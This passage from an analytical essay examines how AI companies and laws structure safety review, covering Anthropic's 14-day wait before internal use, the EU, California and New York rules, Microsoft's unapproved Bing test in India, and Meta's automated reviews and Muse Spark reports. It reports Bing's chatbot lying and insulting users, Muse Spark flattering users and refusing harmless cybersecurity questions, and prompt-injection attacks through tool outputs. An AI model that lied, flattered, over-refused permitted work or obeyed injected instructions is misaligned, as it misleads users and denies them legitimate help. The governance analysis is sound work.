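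Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no rule required it to. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding promise, but it also shows that the decision now belongs to the company's leaders. Karpf (2026) objected to this arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, by the time of the delay, the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

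### Fourteen days before internal use

Most safety reviews take place before a product goes on sale. But an AI lab's own researchers are often the first to use a new model, and they use it to build the next one. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's most capable model in July 2026 was an unreleased one known only as "Model 2". A review held only at product launch would not have covered that model.

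Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that models undergo before internal deployment, so some review already existed in August. On 30 November Amodei added a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable.

Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its models now met its own threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research. METR found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The article also reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but adopted a 14-day wait. He called the 14-day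 wait an experiment, said it might be lengthened, and argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

The longer wait would hold back capabilities research much more. Suppose Anthropic trains four such models a year. A 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research for a total of 56 days, or about 15% of the year. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so each model would be almost obsolete before researchers could use it. They could still use the previous model in the meantime, so the company would lose only the newer model's advantage over it.

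A two-week wait also doesn't guarantee a review. If researchers can start on day 15 unless somebody objects, the check is weaker than if they needed the officer's signature. The wait does give evaluators time with the finished model before anyone has built a research programme around it. It would be more useful if Anthropic published what evaluators must complete in that time.

METR's new arrangement with Anthropic may help. Amodei's plan calls for "embedded evaluators with employee-like access", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) says Anthropic has begun working with them. If METR continues to employ these evaluators, they count as independent reviewers despite being called "embedded", because Anthropic does not set their pay. They could ask the trainers questions in person, which METR's reviewers could not do when they had only the August report. Jack Morton recommended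 the same combination of a shared building and separate employers at Bell Laboratories.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Investors seemed untroubled by the delays, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders always punish a company for slowing down.

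### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover how AI companies divide responsibility for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI, all three build on company policies like Anthropic's.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sign, for their most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, on similar terms, from January 2027 |
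| What they must assign | Oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk | Internal governance, in whatever form they choose | Much as in California |
| What they must publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework |
| When they must report serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
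| Must a reviewer inside the company be able to block a release? | No | No | No |

The European code, published in July 2025, is the most useful on independence. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. Under the code's eighth safety commitment, they agree to divide responsibility for "systemic risks" (large-scale harms from the most capable models) among the board, executives and operating teams.

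It also describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. A board committee oversees the work, and the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks they create. An executive who runs neither research nor products supports and monitors those executives. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the system works. The people with these duties must get enough staff, money, computing power and information, the last of which Google's responsibility staff feared losing.

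Neither a chief science officer nor OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety would qualify as the monitoring executive in this model. Neither company is in breach as a result, because each could give the monitoring job to someone else or satisfy the commitment in another way. But the code treats separating research from monitoring as the normal arrangement, and both companies have combined research and safety in one senior job.

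The code lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but it gives no individual at the company a veto. European law also gives no veto to the qualified person who monitors a medicine's side effects. The AI Act does let the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's law, in force since January 2026, depends mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures this happens. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so the law would cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an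 anonymous way to report.

The law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document for California's requirements, so breaking its voluntary policy would not automatically break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with just enough revenue to face the full set of duties takes in every 18 hours or so.

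The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law. That version required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee the companies.

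Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, which these state laws don't provide. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered his proposals in June and predicted that rivals would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own lead. In November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for a law to block the training or release of models whose abilities had outrun their safety measures. The FDA already has a similar power over new drugs, and a drug company can't get around it by changing who reports to whom.

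## Microsoft and Meta: review in the company that ships the product

Microsoft sells products built on models that OpenAI trains, so the handoff from research to product is between two companies. The two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models at this handoff, but in 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on people in India without the board's approval. Meta trains its own models and puts them into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its reviewers took part when the company wrote rules for its chatbots, but they approved a document that let the bots have romantic conversations with children.

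### A board between two companies

Microsoft licensed OpenAI's models for its Bing search engine, Office, Windows and its cloud service, Azure. Only a few Microsoft teams could see the models' code and weights (the numbers that training produces), according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times. Most people at Microsoft could therefore test a model's answers but had to ask OpenAI why it gave them.

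In an October 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up their joint board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before its use in another product. Microsoft said they had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

The board was sensibly designed because it let Microsoft's staff learn what the people who trained the models knew and gave OpenAI's staff a say in what Microsoft launched. But it could review only what the companies brought to it.

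### Bing in India

By November 2022, people in India were using a Bing chatbot called Sidney or Sydney, and some had complained about its behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The complaints drew little attention until the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to them after the wider launch, Al-Sibai wrote in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*.

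Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Business Today (2023), drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. Users soon got replies that included insults, lies, sulking and claims that the chatbot knew who its enemies were. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and spent months fixing the chatbot.

Microsoft said at the time that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it could improve such a product only by letting people use it. This is the trial-and-error approach that David Robinson later criticized at OpenAI. The complaints from India weaken this defence, because users had reported similar behaviour more than two months before the launch. Either the people deciding on the launch did not know about the complaints, or they did not think them serious enough to delay it.

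Microsoft changed its account of the test. In February 2023 a spokesperson said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Semafor noted that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the Indian tests, although transparency was one of the company's principles for responsible AI.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, gave a different version in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. He said some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any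 other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, they describe an employee asking Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the directors. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

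Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but Hilton's account supports his, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to confirm an embarrassing test if it had never happened. It is unclear which body had authority over a trial in 2022, because Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, while Shaw said a predecessor of the board had approved the 2023 launch. Some people at Microsoft may not have considered a limited trial a release, much as Google later argued that an "experimental" Gemini model did not yet need its safety documents.

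If Kokotajlo and Shaw are both right about the approvals, the review failed twice. Microsoft bypassed it for the trial, and the reviewers then approved a full launch after users had complained. OpenAI could have made the trial harder to start by withholding each new version until the board had approved it. Once Microsoft had a working copy, the board depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

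### Microsoft's own reviewers

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team. The team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 had reduced it to about seven. Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible AI staff in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, the central office that writes the company's rules.

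The team Microsoft lost had done a different job from that office, which wrote the company's principles and remained in place. Former members told Platformer that product staff often did not know how to apply the principles, and that their team had shown them how. This was translation in Carlile's sense, because the team explained what the principles meant for a particular product.

Microsoft has presented its work on Bing more favourably, using its responsible AI review of the new Bing as a case study in *Governing AI*, a policy paper for India. In July 2023, it also promised that experts independent of the product teams would test high-risk systems before release by trying to make them misbehave (Microsoft, 2023). That would have made the testers more independent, but the Bing case suggests that finding a problem was not the main difficulty.

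It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models in 2026. In a joint statement that February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that OpenAI's new funding and partners did not change the terms of their relationship. This gives no reason to think they abolished the board, but it does not establish that it still meets. Microsoft also has its own release process, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has separate chapters on deployment safety and on a program for sensitive uses and emerging technologies.

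### Meta automates its product reviews

Meta created a Responsible AI team in 2019. In November 2023 The Information reported that the company had split up the team and moved most members to its generative AI product team and others to the group that runs its AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would still support this work across the company. The move brought them closer to the chatbots Meta was building, but put them under managers who had products to launch.

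Meta had a separate system of privacy and integrity reviews for changes to its apps. Human reviewers checked, for example, whether a new feature could harm children or spread false information, and a product team could not launch until they approved. In 2025 Meta began replacing most of this human review with software. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments.

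Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but the product team usually decides whether to ask for human review. The change therefore gave the software and the product team much of the reviewers' authority to stop a launch, as well as their work. A launch that once needed a reviewer's approval now usually goes ahead unless the software or the product team refers it to a reviewer.

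Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the software's decisions. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are not obviously low-risk. Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of these decisions for the European Union, where the law is stricter.

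There is a reasonable case for the plan. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated effort, though people would still have to check the software. Reviewers freed from approving every minor change could spend longer on the difficult ones. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, also saw room for some automation, but he warned that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking.

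The questionnaire is a weak point because a team can report only risks that it has noticed and that the form covers. A human reviewer can ask follow-up questions that aren't on the form, but Meta's process brings in a reviewer only after someone decides the project is unusual.

Audits may not make up for this. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes, the software approves 900 of them, and nine of those hide a serious risk. If auditors check a random 5% of the 900, they will miss all nine about 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). Random sampling suited Bell's telephones, but it is much worse at finding a few dangerous changes among hundreds of harmless ones. Meta's auditors would need to concentrate on the riskiest subjects.

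### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots. The Reuters article, reprinted by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, says the rules let the bots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed the bots to produce false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

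The document was more than 200 pages long. It recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters raised. It did not comment on the passage about race and declined to provide the revised document. The Decoder reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm.

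Stone's reply does not explain how passages that contradicted Meta's policies got past three departments. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages closely, or each department checked for its own kind of problem and assumed another would catch the rest. Or the reviewers may have read the passages and thought them acceptable. Better procedures could help in the first two cases, but the third would be a failure of judgement.

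Meta's reviewers had the chance to object to the rules but approved them, so more independence or a stronger veto would not have been enough. That is the main difference from Microsoft's test of Bing in India, which a technical lock on unapproved models could have prevented. The approval also affected every later check, because a tester who compared a chatbot with the written standards would have passed one that flirted with a child. It took an outside reporter to question the standards themselves.

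### Meta's superintelligence lab

Meta Superintelligence Labs now builds the company's most advanced models, called Muse. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes how the company reviews these models for catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer, who leads the lab. Together they rate how dangerous a model would be without its protections. Either of them can then ask for more tests, require stronger protections or approve release, although another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment.

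This is embedded review, because the director depends on the head of the lab for staff, money and computing power. OpenAI made a similar choice when it put research and safety under one vice-president. Meta also has checks outside the lab. New launches across the company must go through a risk review, an internal governance group oversees the product teams' compliance, and the board of directors oversees the whole system. The framework does not specify how much of the launch review is now automated.

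Meta is also developing a confidential way for employees to report breaches of the framework. All reports will ultimately reach the governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so both executives would see a complaint about either of them. Anthropic, by contrast, has a separate route for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The lab applied the framework to Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, summarizes the tests. The full account, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April. Without protections, Muse Spark reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added filters and monitoring, then judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer and the director were the key decision-makers in the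 review, which included the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams and ended in sign-off on the ratings. Legal and policy staff had also approved the chatbot rules, so their part in this review is only modest reassurance.

Before the full release, Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of its users. The framework requires a preliminary assessment before such a trial if the model is likely to be more capable in one of the dangerous areas. Meta says it did one and turned on its chemical and biological protections before the trial. A rule like this would have settled whether a trial such as Microsoft's in India needed a review, but it might not have caught Bing's insults, because the framework covers only catastrophic risks.

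The lab tested both the model alone and the finished assistant, and the results differed. On Meta's own test, the model flattered users or gave in to them 62.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the assistant in its slower "thinking" mode. But the assistant's default mode refused 30.3% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while the model alone refused 11.0%. The model's results alone would have overstated the assistant's flattery and understated its needless refusals. Meta also warned that it may update the assistant often, so the results describe it only around the time of launch.

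Meta was less open about ordinary harms. It published detailed scores for chemical and biological risks, but no figures for how well the assistant followed its content safety policies on subjects such as violence and child safety. After the chatbot rules, outsiders have most reason to want the missing figures. Meta said it had set internal thresholds, partly by comparison with competitors' systems, and had made sure the assistant met them.

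The lab did test for one danger before customers could encounter it. Muse Spark's assistant could not yet use outside tools connected by customers, but Meta attacked the model with instructions hidden in the material such tools return. About 12% of the attacks succeeded on one benchmark. On 9 July Meta published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) for a new version that outside developers could connect to their own tools, and the rate had fallen to 0.7%. This is a good example of how reviewers who work beside the people training a model can have time to find a weakness before it affects customers.

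Meta could no longer rule out a "high risk" rating for cyberattacks before protections, but again judged the risk remaining after them "moderate or lower". This time the section on governance did not name the people who made the decision. Meta also advised developers to add their own safeguards, such as strict limits on which tools the model may use. Much like Microsoft's product teams with OpenAI's models, those developers now have to judge the safety of a product built on a model that another company trained.
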